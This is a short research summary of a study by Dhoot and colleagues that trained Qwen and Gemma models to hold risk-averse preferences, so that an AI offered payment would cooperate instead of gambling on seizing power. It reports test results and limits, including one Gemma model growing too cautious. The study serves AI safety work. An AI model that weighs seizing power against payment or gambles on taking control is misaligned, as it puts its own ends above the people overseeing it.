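This agent values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it prefers a sure $40. Extra money soon adds almost nothing to its utility, so even a 50 per cent chance of unlimited wealth, with nothing if it loses, is worth only about $69 to it, and a 99 per cent chance about $460. People could therefore afford to pay such an AI to cooperate, provided it trusted them to pay and was not certain of winning.

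Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to behave as if a first-person description of this character were always in their instructions. On tests in unfamiliar formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on examples. The method had no such advantage on the two Gemma models, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious when a gamble was only slightly worth taking. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

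These tests used imaginary money, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real chance to seize power. Even an agent with exactly the intended preferences would choose the coin flip over a sure $5, so people would still have to make cooperation worth more to it than that.
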